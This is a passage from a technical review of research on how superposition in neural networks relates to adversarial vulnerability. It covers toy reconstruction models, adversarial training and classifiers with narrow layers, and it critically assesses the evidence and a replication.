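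They compared two requirements. The first is that the expected number of wrong outputs should shrink to zero as the network grows. The second is that the probability of any wrong output should shrink to zero. The dimensions needed when ln s is negligible compared with ln N are:

| Requirement | Threshold fixed at 1.5 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors shrinks to zero | 16 s ln N | 4 s ln N |
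| Probability of any error shrinks to zero | 8 s ln N | 2 s ln N |

At either threshold, the first requirement takes twice as many dimensions as the second. A rough calculation for the fixed threshold explains why. The interference in one readout has a typical size of √(s/d). For a pair with one active and one inactive feature, the layer makes an error when their combined interference exceeds 0.5. The probability of this is roughly e^(−d/16s), and there are about sN such pairs, so the expected number of errors is about sN·e^(−d/16s). That number shrinks to zero only if d exceeds about 16s ln N.

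Whether any error occurs depends only on the largest interference among the active features and the largest among the inactive ones. There are so many more inactive features that their largest interference is the greater of the two, at about √(s/d)·√(2 ln N). This is below 0.5 when d exceeds 8s ln N.

Between these two values, errors are rare but occur in large groups. Suppose d is 12s ln N. The probability that some active feature has interference above 0.25 is about s/N^0.375. When that happens, every AND involving the feature uses the same inflated readout. About N^0.625 inactive features also have interference above 0.25, and each produces a false AND with the active feature. The average number of errors is therefore about (s/N^0.375) × N^0.625 = sN^0.25, which grows with N even though the probability of any error shrinks.

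This effect depends on sharing readouts. Li and colleagues show that the gap between the two requirements disappears if no two ANDs have a feature in common. There is also no gap when the layer only has to recover individual features.

In one simulation with 1,024 active features, the outputs were correct for all 4,096 random inputs, but the calculated expected number of errors was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹. Testing thousands of random inputs can therefore miss the rare events that cause most of the expected errors. But the simulation assumed N = 1,024⁶⁴ features, a 193-digit number. With N = 1,024⁴, or about a trillion features, the dimensions needed for the two requirements differ by only about a tenth at the fixed threshold, so the effect is probably modest in networks of practical size.

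All of these thresholds assume that the active features are chosen without regard to their directions. They do not cover inputs that an attacker selects because their features are badly aligned. Natural inputs do not fit the assumption perfectly either, because some features regularly occur together and training can arrange their directions accordingly. Li and colleagues leave learned directions as an open question.

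A worst-case guarantee does cover chosen combinations, but only if at most s features are active. With more active features, the network may still work, as the pentagon does with some sets of three, but the theorem no longer rules out an error.

### Does cleaning up between layers help?

Hänni et al. and Adler and Shavit both use rounding to stop errors from spreading. In Adler and Shavit's construction, rounding restores every value to exactly 0 or 1, so errors do not build up, however many layers the network has. Rounding could also protect a network against some inputs that the theorems do not cover, because it removes small errors whatever their cause.

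Rounding activations should be most useful against the diffuse changes that Gorton and Lewis describe, which grow from layer to layer. It would stop this growth at the first layer where the errors were still small, so an attacker would have to push at least one value past the rounding point.

Once a value passes that point, rounding makes the error worse. In the pentagon, if A and C are active and the network rounds each readout at 0.5, it sets A and C to 0 and B to 1. The next layer then receives the same input as if only B were active, with no sign that the readouts were ambiguous.

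Rounding also cannot reduce the number of features that are truly active. If an input has twice as many as the theorem allows, a layer that rounds perfectly will pass all of them on. Logical operations can then increase the number further. In a network that computes every pairwise AND, ten active features produce 45 active outputs and twenty produce 190, so doubling the number of active features more than quadruples the number of active outputs. A network that computes only selected ANDs may avoid this growth.

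Trained networks may have learned some form of error correction. As weak evidence for this, Hänni and colleagues cite experiments by Heimersheim and Mendel on GPT-2 small, an early language model, in which small changes to an activation vector barely affected the output. A network with error correction would tolerate interference up to a point and then make errors abruptly, so its response to small disturbances would reveal little about its response to larger ones.

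## Adversarial vulnerability in toy reconstruction models

The reconstruction model makes it easy to study an attacker who knows the weights, because the attacker can read every overlap from W and set every feature value directly. Elhage and colleagues attacked such models in 2022, and Gorton and Lewis extended their experiments in 2025. Both found that models with more superposition are easier to attack, at least with changes spread across many features.

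### An attack computed from the weights

Elhage and colleagues first tried to find attacks by gradient descent. This worked poorly on very sparse data, where the ReLUs output zero 99% of the time. If a readout is well below its threshold, a tiny change to the input leaves the output at zero. The gradient is then zero and gives the attacker no direction to follow, even when a slightly larger change would do damage. This problem, called gradient masking, can make a model look more robust than it is.

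They therefore derived the attack from the weights. Suppose the attacker wants to move the readout of feature j. Changing each feature value xᵢ by δᵢ moves the readout by

Δrⱼ = Σᵢ δᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ)

where the sum includes feature j itself, whose overlap with its own direction is 1. Let e be the budget, meaning the greatest length that the list of changes may have. For a given length, the sum is largest when each δᵢ is proportional to the overlap vᵢ · vⱼ. The most aligned features therefore change most, and the readout moves by

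Δrⱼ = e · √(Σᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)²)

Elhage and colleagues calculated this attack for every feature and used the one that harmed the model most. They limited each attack's length to 10% of the average length of an input.

Without superposition, all the overlaps except the target's own are zero, so the readout moves by e. With random directions of length 1, each of the other N − 1 squared overlaps averages 1/d, so the squared overlaps sum to about 1 + N/d. When N is much larger than d, the readout therefore moves by about e√(N/d). With 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, N/d is 100, so a perturbation of the same size moves the readout about ten times as far. Only 1% of that movement comes from changing the target feature itself, and the rest is interference.

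A better arrangement of the directions would hardly help, because random directions are already within 1% of the lower bound on total squared overlap. Reducing the largest overlaps would hinder an attacker who activates a few well-chosen features, but not one who changes every feature.

The two attackers need changes of very different sizes. Suppose ten features have activation 1 and the rest are inactive, so the input has length √10, or about 3.2. The table gives the smallest change that raises an inactive target's readout by 0.5, for the same 100,000 random directions.

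| Features the attacker changes | Length of the change | Share of the input's length |
|---|---|---|
| The target alone | 0.50 | 16% |
| The ten others most aligned with it | 1.3 | 40% |
| All 100,000, in proportion to overlap | 0.05 | 1.6% |

Activating the ten features most aligned with the target takes a longer change than activating the target directly. A change spread across every feature needs to be only one tenth as long as one that activates the target directly, and it moves most features by less than 0.0002. An attacker who can only make changes of limited length therefore has little reason to look for a harmful combination of a few features.

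The resulting inputs are unlike anything in the training data. The attack makes nearly every value non-zero, but with 100 features, each independently active on 10% of inputs, the chance that all of them are active at once is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. The attack also gives many inactive features negative values, which never occur in the data. If the attacker could only raise inactive features, about half of the overlaps would be unusable, and the effect in the example would fall from ten times to about seven times.

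These calculations stop before the ReLU, which removes part of the disturbance. Experiments are needed to measure how much damage remains in a trained model.

### Vulnerability and features per dimension

Elhage and colleagues found that adversarial vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and that it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They point out that more training data might not help, because even with unlimited sparse data, the model with the lowest average loss uses superposition. The vulnerability therefore need not be caused by overfitting.

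*Toy Models of Superposition* does not estimate how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in real networks, and it notes that there are compelling explanations that do not involve superposition.

Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 equally important features and 20 dimensions. They trained 30 models on data of varying sparsity, from every feature always active to each active on 10% of inputs. They kept the attack budget at 10% of the average input length. With an attack like that of Elhage and colleagues, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability across the models was about 0.99.

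A correlation this high shows that the two quantities rise together, but it cannot distinguish a steady rise from an accelerating one. With the best possible arrangement of equal-length directions, and ignoring the ReLU, the squared error in the target's output grows in proportion to N/d. The same attack also disturbs the other outputs, and the squared error over all outputs grows in proportion to (N/d)². At five features per dimension, the maximum for 100 features in 20 dimensions with directions of length 1, the error would be five times that of a model without superposition under the first rule and 25 times under the second. Yet x and x² have a correlation of about 0.99 when x runs evenly from 1 to 5.

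For their main results, Gorton and Lewis used a different attack, because an attack on one output does not necessarily raise the total error most, and the model's loss measures the total error. They added a little noise to the input to get past the gradient masking, then took one step along the gradient.

When the attacker measures error against the original input, the gradient is a weighted sum of the single-target attacks. Each output contributes in proportion to its current error, and outputs that the ReLU holds at zero contribute nothing. The gradient attack therefore spreads its budget over the outputs that can change.

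With this attack, vulnerability still rose overall, but it fell sharply when the models stored their features in opposite pairs. A model with more superposition can therefore be harder to attack than one with less. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of features are safer than others, and leave the explanation for future work.

The ReLU partly explains this. In an opposite pair with no bias, the two readouts are x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, so they can never both be positive. The worst change of length e raises x₁ and lowers x₂ by equal amounts, which moves the readouts by √2·e in opposite directions. Without the ReLU, the squared error would be 4e². If x₁ is the larger value, the ReLU keeps the second output at zero, and the squared error is only 2e². In arrangements with positive overlaps, several outputs that share dimensions can be positive together, so the ReLU removes less of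 the error.

### Does changing the sparsity isolate superposition?

Gorton and Lewis varied the sparsity of the data in their sweep, which they describe as an intervention on superposition. Changing sparsity changes the amount of superposition, but it also changes the inputs on which they measured robustness. Any quantity that rises steadily with sparsity would correlate strongly with vulnerability across the 30 models, whether or not it caused the errors.

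Gorton and Lewis acknowledge this problem and give two replies. One is that the change in the data should make sparse models look more robust. When fewer features are active, the ReLU holds more outputs at zero, so the attack has fewer outputs to change. The sweep would then underestimate the effect of superposition.

If the average length is taken over each model's own inputs, the budget for changing an input is about 0.58 for the densest data and 0.18 for the sparsest. The sparse models were more vulnerable even though the permitted change was about a third as long.

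However, another difference weakens the reply. When every feature is active on every training input, a small change to all of them produces an input much like the training data. When only 10% are active, the same kind of change produces an input unlike any the model was trained on. As the sweep increased superposition, it therefore also made the attacks less like the training data.

An unfamiliar combination of features would do no special harm by itself in this model. If 100 features had 100 dimensions, the model could give each feature its own direction at a right angle to the rest. It would then pass the attacker's change through to the output without enlarging it, however sparse the training data had been. Storing more features would not alone enlarge the change either. The readout formula implies that the enlargement comes from overlaps between feature directions. It is uncertain how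 much of the measured rise in vulnerability comes from extra overlap and how much from biases and weights that training fitted to different data.

The other reply compares ordinary models with models that underwent adversarial training on data of the same sparsity. The adversarially trained models had fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable. This comparison avoids the problem of different inputs, but adversarial training can also lower vulnerability in other ways, such as by changing the biases, so the fall in superposition may not account for all of the improvement. The adversarially trained models were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so something else must have changed too.

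A cleaner test would keep the data fixed and vary the number of dimensions. One could train models with 20, 50 and 100 dimensions on the same 100 features at the same sparsity, then attack them with the same perturbation budget. The inputs would then be the same and the attacks equally unusual for every model, though the models' biases would still differ.

The sweep also has a limited range. Even in the sparsest data, an average of ten of the 100 features are active, in a layer of only 20 dimensions. With random directions, the interference in a typical readout would be about 0.4 on ordinary inputs, where the average active feature has a value of 0.5. Trained directions can interfere less, but these models are still far from having few active features relative to dimensions. They show how an attack increases errors in a crowded layer, whereas the hypothesis concerns networks that are accurate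 on ordinary inputs and fail on special ones.

A reconstruction model also has no clear equivalent of a wrong answer. If the target is the original input, even a model that copied its input perfectly would have an error of e after an attack, because it would copy the attacker's change. Stevinson and colleagues tested classifiers because a classifier's answer can stay right when its scores change slightly.

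### What features per dimension measures

The results depend on features per dimension being a sound measure of superposition. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) object that this measure changes with the scale of the weights, and that researchers can calculate it only when they know the true features. They add that Elhage and colleagues never intended it as a general measure.

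An ordinary ReLU layer without biases illustrates the problem of scale. Doubling the layer's weights and halving those of the next layer leaves the network's output unchanged on every input, but it quadruples the measure, which sums squared weights. The two networks are equally robust, so comparing their features per dimension would be meaningless.

The reconstruction model does not allow this rescaling, because it stores and reads features with the same matrix. Doubling W multiplies every readout by four, and there is no later layer to undo the change. The loss fixes the scale, because a stored feature needs a column of W with length close to 1. The objection rules out applying the measure directly to trained networks, but it does not undermine the correlation in the toy models.

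Elhage and colleagues also define a measure for individual features that does not depend on scale. The dimensionality of feature i is

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is column i scaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself has dimensionality 1, a feature in an opposite pair has 1/2, and a feature in a pentagon has 2/5. If all columns have length 1, the denominator is the sum that determines the strength of the single-target attack. The attack then moves the readout of feature i by e/√Dᵢ, or about 1.4e in an opposite pair and 1.6e in a pentagon. The link between this kind of vulnerability and superposition is thus partly a matter of definition, since both depend on the same squared overlaps.

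Scale is a bigger problem when comparing ordinary and adversarial training, because the two methods minimise different losses, which may produce columns of different lengths. If every column became 10% shorter, features per dimension would fall by 19%, although the model would still store every feature at the same angles. Fewer features per dimension after adversarial training could therefore mean that the model stores fewer features, stores the same features more weakly, or both.

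### Training against attacks

If superposition causes vulnerability, training a model to resist attacks should reduce superposition. Elhage and colleagues briefly tested this by training models against the best attack on a randomly chosen feature. Superposition fell, but eliminating it required attacks with a norm 80% as large as the input's. They considered this unsatisfactory, and the resources needed for adversarial training put them off exploring it further.

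Gorton and Lewis carried out the experiment in more detail. They trained a new set of models over the same range of sparsity for 150,000 steps, giving equal weight to the loss on clean inputs and the loss on attacked ones. Each attack added a vector 10% as long as the input. At a given sparsity, the adversarially trained models were less vulnerable and had fewer features per dimension.

In a close comparison of one ordinary and one robust model, the mean interference between different features was about twice as large in the ordinary one. Clean inputs activated only a few features in either model, but attacked inputs activated many interfering features in the ordinary model and few in the robust one.

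Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign that attacks exploit the geometry of superposition. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because the gradient attack is computed from the overlaps. Apart from the added noise, it changes only features that overlap with an output that can respond. Attacks will therefore spread more widely in a model with many strong overlaps than in a model with few, so the contrast mostly reflects the difference in overlaps they had already measured.

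The robust models kept much the same geometry as ordinary models trained at the same sparsity. Shrinking all columns equally would produce this result, because it weakens every overlap but leaves the angles unchanged. However, each column would have to lose about 30% of its length for shrinkage alone to halve the interference, and a feature active alone would then come out at half its proper strength unless the bias made up the difference. More likely, adversarial training also removes some features altogether.

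Outside toy models, researchers disagree about whether making a network more robust reduces superposition. Gorton and Lewis report that robust versions of ResNet18 also show signs of less superposition, while Bereska and colleagues find that adversarial training can increase it.

### Which features does a robust model drop?

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi counted the features that adversarial training removes. The model again had 100 features and 20 dimensions, and a feature counted as dropped if its column was shorter than 0.01. A feature stored that weakly contributes almost nothing to the output, so the count excludes features that only shrank slightly. When all features had the same range of values, adversarially trained models dropped more features than ordinary models at each of four sparsity levels (0.78, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.90).

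Elimadi chose these levels because the difference appears there. At a sparsity of 0.98 or more, both kinds of training stored every feature. This exception matters because very sparse features are the ones superposition is supposed to accommodate. Gorton and Lewis did not test their models on features this sparse, since their sparsest data had a sparsity of 0.90.

Elimadi then tested whether the dropped features were the ones that interfered most. Elimadi scaled every column to length 1 and added up each feature's overlaps with all the others. Dropped features had higher totals on average, while retained features had totals close to −1. Elimadi interprets a total of −1 as a sign of an opposite pair, the arrangement that best prevents features from activating one another.

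This interpretation has two problems. A dropped feature has almost no weight left, so its scaled direction is based on what little remains. That direction's overlaps have no noticeable effect in the finished model, and they do not show how much the feature interfered before training removed it.

A total of −1 also does not identify an opposite pair, because a feature's overlaps add up to −1 whenever its direction belongs to a group that sums to zero and is perpendicular to everything else. Opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons all have this total, although they respond differently to an attack.

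Elimadi labelled the features of a second dataset in advance. The code multiplied the values of 30 "robust" features by 6.0 and those of 70 "non-robust" features by 0.2. The labels come from a theory of adversarial examples in which classifiers rely on useful patterns that small changes can destroy. At all four sparsity levels, adversarial training dropped the 70 non-robust features and no others. Ordinary training dropped no features at sparsities of 0.88 and 0.90.

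The design made this outcome very likely. The budget was 10% of the average input length, and the large features determine nearly all of that length. Elimadi's code draws each value at random between 0 and 1 and sets it to zero unless it exceeds the sparsity level S. At S = 0.90, an active value therefore lies between 0.9 and 1 before scaling. After scaling, an active robust feature is about 5.7 and an active non-robust feature is at most 0.2. On average, three robust and seven non-robust features are active, which gives an input length of about 9.4 and a budget of 0.94.

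The budget is thus almost five times the full size of a non-robust feature but only about one sixth the size of a typical robust one. It also exceeds the combined length of all the active non-robust features in a typical input, which is about 0.5, so an attacker could erase all of them without using the whole budget. At S = 0.78, the budget is nearly seven times the full size of a non-robust feature.

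Keeping the small features also does little to reduce the model's error. At S = 0.90, storing all 70 perfectly, instead of always outputting their average values, would reduce the squared error by only about 0.23 per input. The squared budget is 0.88, and every overlap that the extra features create can amplify the damage from a change of that size. Dropping the small features is therefore a net benefit once it removes a modest part of this amplification. This requires no special property of the features other than their small size.

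Elimadi interprets the constant count of 70 as a sign that non-robust features directly obstruct the training objective. But the budget greatly exceeded the size of these features at every sparsity level, so we would also expect a constant count from their size alone.

The paper acknowledges that the setting is far from classification and that the results can depend on the ratio between the two amplitudes. In the original theory, a non-robust feature helps to predict the correct label, but this setting has no labels, and "non-robust" means only that the feature is small. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that adversarial training can reduce superposition by removing features that are small compared with the attack.

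Giving the features a continuous range of sizes would show whether the cutoff moves with the budget. Alternatively, one could keep the two groups and reduce the budget to 2% of the input length, about the size of a single non-robust feature at S = 0.90. If adversarial training still dropped all 70, the size of the budget relative to each feature would no longer be enough to explain why.

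## Adversarial attacks on classifiers with a narrow layer

Unlike a reconstruction model, a classifier can give a plainly wrong answer, so Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues studied classifiers in which the information about all the classes passes through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. The work first appeared as *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), and a revised version with more image experiments followed in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference. The features in these experiments are the classes, so N is the number of classes and d is the width of the narrow layer.

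### A task with a known right answer

When researchers slightly alter a photograph of a cat, they assume it still shows a cat because the change is too small to matter to a person, but they can't prove it. Stevinson and colleagues avoided this assumption by using a synthetic task whose correct answer they could calculate. Each input is a list of numbers divided into N groups, one for each class. Each number is either zero or a random value between 0 and 1, and counts as evidence for its class. The correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum.

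After an attack, adding up the groups again gives the true class of the changed input. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's prediction but not the true class.

The network has two linear steps:

h = Wx

z = Dh

The matrix W compresses the input x to d numbers, and the matrix D turns these into N scores, one for each class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. The main version has no ReLU and no biases. Column vᵢ of W is the direction in which the network stores input value i, and row w_c of D is the direction along which it reads the score of class c. After training, all the values in a group had nearly the same direction, and the network read the class along that direction too.

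When d is smaller than N, some class directions overlap, so evidence for one class also changes the scores of others.

### The most damaging small change

Suppose an attacker wants the network to answer B instead of A. The attacker must make the score of B exceed the score of A, so what matters is the difference between them:

z_B − z_A = (w_B − w_A) · h

Adding a change δ to the input moves h by Wδ. The difference in scores therefore moves by

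(w_B − w_A) · Wδ = Σᵢ δᵢgᵢ, where gᵢ = vᵢ · (w_B − w_A)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most ‖δ‖‖g‖, and it reaches that value only when δ is a positive multiple of g. For a budget ε on the length of the change, the best attack is therefore

δ = ε g / ‖g‖

and it moves the difference in scores by ε‖g‖. Without overlap, gᵢ is zero for every input value that belongs to neither A nor B. With overlap, the attacker also gains by changing evidence for unrelated classes.

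An idealised example shows how much this helps. Six classes each have one input value and a direction of length 1, and the directions lie 60 degrees apart in a plane. The input value for class A is 1 and the others are 0. The table gives the smallest change that makes the score of the neighbouring class B equal to that of A.

| Class | Evidence before | Evidence after | Score before | Score after |
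|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.917 | 1 | 0.75 |
| B | 0 | 0.083 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| C | 0 | 0.167 | −0.5 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.083 | −1 | −0.75 |
| E | 0 | −0.083 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| F | 0 | −0.167 | 0.5 | 0 |

Class A still has more than five times as much evidence as any other class, but the slightest further perturbation changes the network's output to B. Although the attack is meant to change the output from A to B, it changes the evidence for C and F the most. C lies just beyond B, so adding evidence for C moves the layer's activations away from A and towards B. F lies on the other side of A, so removing evidence for F has the same effect.

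The whole change has a length of 0.29. With perpendicular directions, the attacker would need a length of 0.71, and at that point the evidence for B would equal the evidence for A, so the true answer would be about to change as well. As in the reconstruction model, part of the attacker's advantage comes from negative values. Without them, the attacker would need a length of 0.38.

### Gradient attacks follow the formula

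Stevinson and colleagues compared this formula with attacks that PGD found by following gradients. They measured the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two changes in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. It averaged 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random changes of the same length scored about 0.

In 2026 an independent team repeated the synthetic experiments and retrained the image classifiers, which are available as Second Look Research's *Bottleneck ViTs for superposition-driven adversarial vulnerability*. The team obtained similarities of 1.00 in all three settings. It attributes the difference from the original results to running PGD until it found the best change it could, whereas the original attack stopped as soon as the answer changed.

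The close match between the attacks and the formula is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks. The list g is the gradient of the difference in scores, and in a linear network this gradient is the same at every input, so a competent gradient attack will point along it however the network arranges its classes. In the replication, when the layer had as many dimensions as classes, attacks still matched the formula but failed to change the answer. The match confirms that the algebra describes the attack, but the robust accuracies are better evidence of whether overlap makes the attack more effective.

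A random change is also an easy baseline to beat, since most directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to any given one. The replicators therefore used a harder baseline, random changes that fooled the network. These had similarities to the formula of 0.64, 0.43 and 0.21 in the three settings, still well below those of PGD.

The results of two further tests by Stevinson and colleagues follow less directly from the algebra. The first test added a ReLU and biases to the output, and the similarity stayed at 0.96 for 30 classes and 0.92 for 90. They left out the six-class version because many of its outputs got stuck at zero early in training. The second test used attacks that rely only on the network's outputs. SPSA, which estimates the gradient by trying small changes, reached 0.86 for 30 classes and 0.79 for 90. Square Attack, which searches at random without estimating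 a gradient, reached 0.55 for 90 classes. An attacker without access to the weights therefore finds much the same weakness, though less precisely.

### More classes per dimension, less robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly under attack. Stevinson and colleagues measured it with a budget of 0.2 while varying the number of classes per dimension, N/d, in layers of two and five dimensions. The replicators repeated the measurement:

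| Classes per dimension | d = 2, original | d = 2, replication | d = 5, original | d = 5, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

Robust accuracy falls down every column as the number of classes and the overlap between them rise, so either might be responsible. Comparing across columns helps to separate the two effects. Robust accuracy was 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions, but 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions. The network with more classes was much more robust because it had more dimensions in which to represent them. The corresponding figures in the replication were 70.5% and 18.7%.

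This is close to the experiment that was missing for the reconstruction models, which would change the layer's width but keep the same kind of data. It is stronger evidence that overlap causes vulnerability than the sweep over sparsity was.

Overlap between evenly spaced classes is enough on its own to produce a fall in robustness of roughly the size measured. Suppose that each class has one input value and each input has one active value, spread evenly between 0 and 1. With six classes in two dimensions, an attack needs a length of 0.29 times the active value, so a budget of 0.2 is enough whenever that value is below 0.69. The same calculation predicts that 100% of inputs are robust with two classes, 60% with four, 31% with six and 0% with eight. The original measurements were 98.7%, 75.8%, 31.0% and 11.1%. The agreement at six classes is partly luck, since trained networks do not space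 their classes perfectly and PGD does not always find the best attack.

The replicators attribute the differences in magnitude to two choices. At d = 2, their networks were more robust because they trained them for 20,000 steps instead of the original 5,000. At d = 5 with two or more classes per dimension, their figures were lower because they ran a stronger attack, with random starting points, larger steps and five restarts. The paper describes this attack, but the released code does not include the setting. For ten classes in five dimensions, the published robust accuracy was 87.2%, compared with 97.0% using the released code and 70.5% using the replicators' own attack.

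These differences also cast doubt on a smaller claim by Stevinson and colleagues, that a wider layer is more robust at the same number of classes per dimension. In the replication, the wider layer was less robust at one and two classes per dimension, about equal at three, and more robust only at four.

### Were there any successful attacks without superposition?

In the 2025 version, Stevinson and colleagues also attacked networks with as many dimensions as classes. They made 1,000 attempts and reported no successful adversarial examples at any budget. However, their table lists robust accuracies of 98.7% and 92.0% for the same ratio of classes to dimensions, which seem to imply that some attacks succeeded.

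Attacks that change the true class cannot explain the gap. When two classes are perpendicular and an input has one active value, a perturbation of length 0.2 can change the true class if that value is below about 0.28. This would be the case for more than a quarter of such inputs. If these attacks counted as failures, robust accuracy would be far below 98.7%.

The more likely explanation is that training only approximates the ideal geometry. If the class directions are exactly perpendicular and equally long, each score is proportional to the evidence for its class. The network then classifies every input correctly, however unusual, so no adversarial example exists. But suppose the network scales the evidence for A by 0.95 and the evidence for B by 1. An input with evidence of 1 for A and 0.97 for B belongs to A, but the network classifies it as B. An attacker can target this narrow strip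 between the true boundary and the learned one. The network may also misclassify some inputs before any attack, which would lower robust accuracy too. This explanation fits the replicators' finding that longer training raised the figures to 100% and 97.3%.

The guarantee also depends on the task. In the 2025 version, Stevinson and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, finding the remainder when the sum of two whole numbers is divided by a fixed number. Each whole number enters as a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The network learned to represent each number by sines and cosines at a few frequencies, in perpendicular directions, and then used trigonometric identities to combine them.

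The network classified every ordinary input accurately but was easy to attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) changed its answer with a perturbation of length 0.17, and a wave hand-built from the network's own frequencies did so with a length of 0.22. Changing only one entry of the input required a length of 0.97. The attacks never transferred to networks that had learned other frequencies. Certified training, which aims for provable robustness to perturbations up to a set size, made the network harder to attack, but larger perturbations using the same frequencies still worked.

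The changed inputs were unfamiliar, since they had many non-zero entries, whereas each training input had only one. They corrupted the sines and cosines even though the feature directions did not overlap. Unfamiliar combinations can therefore cause errors even in a network that does not use superposition.

### Why the same attack can fool two networks

Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another that was trained separately. Stevinson and colleagues explain this effect, called transfer, by the arrangement of the class directions. The best attack depends only on the inner products between directions. Rotating or reflecting the whole arrangement leaves these inner products unchanged, so two networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation or reflection have the same best attack.

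Independently trained networks can arrange the same classes differently. Six classes can be arranged around a circle in 60 distinct orders, ignoring rotations and reflections. Evidence for class C might push an input from class A towards class B in one network, but away from B in another network where C is on the opposite side of A. An attack that works on the first network may therefore fail on the second.

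Stevinson and colleagues controlled the arrangement through the training data. They used three kinds:

- Uncorrelated: each input value is active independently of the rest.
- Paired: each value in one class has a partner in another class, and the two become active together.
- Globally correlated: the classes form a cycle, and classes close together in the cycle tend to be active together.

The similarity between two networks was measured by calculating the cosine between every pair of class directions in each network and correlating the two sets of cosines. For six classes in two dimensions, similarity averaged 0.18 with uncorrelated data, 0.47 with paired data and 0.92 with globally correlated data. Attacks transferred in 5%, 33% and 98% of cases respectively. The 2025 version, which used seven classes, reported transfer rates of 18%, 32% and 94%.

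Correlations in the data make some arrangements better than others, so separate training runs are more likely to settle on the same one. The paired data fixes only the relation between partners and leaves most of the arrangement undetermined. With 30 classes in ten dimensions, paired data raised the similarity only from 0.17 to 0.26, while globally correlated data raised it to 0.88.

The replicators found the same ranking but different magnitudes for the paired and globally correlated data, which they attributed to different parameter choices. In both versions, the three groups of networks differ in their data as well as their geometry, so something else about correlated data could make attacks transfer more easily. Comparing pairs of networks within one group would remove this difference.

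The replicators also found that features in these classifiers can move close to one another if they are often active together and the layer has few dimensions, as Elhage and colleagues had seen in small reconstruction models. They varied how reliably the partners in a pair were active together. The partners stayed nearly perpendicular in wider layers, but in the narrowest layers they moved towards each other as the correlation rose, until each pair had merged and only about three directions were left.

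If two classes share the same direction, the network cannot determine which has more evidence. This arrangement keeps the pairs of classes apart but loses the distinction within each pair. A very common combination can therefore have the greatest overlap of all, so large overlaps are not limited to combinations that are rare in training. When features often occur together, their overlap can also be helpful, an effect called constructive interference.

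### Image classifiers

To test the explanation on images, Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow linear layer just before the output of standard classifiers. Most of their experiments used vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them as tokens. The simplest dataset was CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, for which they used narrow layers of two, three, five or ten dimensions.

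Each input value in the synthetic task belongs to a class, but pixels do not, so the researchers compared two profiles of each attack. They took one from the class directions in the narrow layer and the other from the change to the image. Each profile has one entry for every class except the original class and the class the attack reached. A high correlation between the profiles means that the overlaps between class directions predict the shape of the attack in the image.

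The table gives this correlation for the vision transformers on CIFAR-10, with attacks limited to two brightness steps per pixel. It also gives their accuracy on clean images, attacked images, and images with ordinary damage such as blur and noise.

| Width of the layer | Profile correlation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% |
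| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% |

The correlation also fell in other architectures as the layer widened. In ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, widening the layer from two dimensions to ten lowered the correlation from 0.80 to 0.33, while the average overlap between class directions fell from 0.60 to 0.12. In the vision transformers on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.34 as the layer widened from 20 dimensions to 100.

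Ordinary training choices can produce attacks with the predicted shape even without a narrow layer. In classifiers without one, increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

The correlation describes the shape of an attack, though, and doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. It should fall almost by definition as overlaps shrink. When the class directions are nearly perpendicular, an attack from cat to dog has almost no predicted effect on the other eight classes, so there is little to correlate except noise.

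Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten removed most of the predicted structure but barely changed how often attacks succeeded. Accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%, and as a share of clean accuracy it fell from 20% to about 15%. By the second measure, the network with the most overlap was slightly more robust than the one with the least, which is the opposite of the synthetic result.

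As the layer narrowed, accuracy on clean and damaged images fell, but accuracy under attack stayed flat. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence against a rival explanation, that narrow layers are fragile simply because they have less capacity. But overlap between the classes also changed greatly across these networks, so the same reasoning counts equally against overlap in this layer as the main cause of the attacks' success.

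A smaller attack budget might reveal a difference between the networks, since so few images survived in any of them that the narrowest layer could hardly have done worse. In the 2025 version, width did have an effect. The researchers trained a vision transformer, froze it, and trained a narrow layer on top. As this layer narrowed, robust accuracy fell as a share of clean accuracy. Attacks made for the narrow version changed the original network's scores in a similar way but did not change its answers. Since only the final layer differed, this is better evidence that overlap can make image classifiers easier to fool. In the later networks, all layers trained together, so the rest of the network could adapt to the narrow layer and might have developed other weaknesses.

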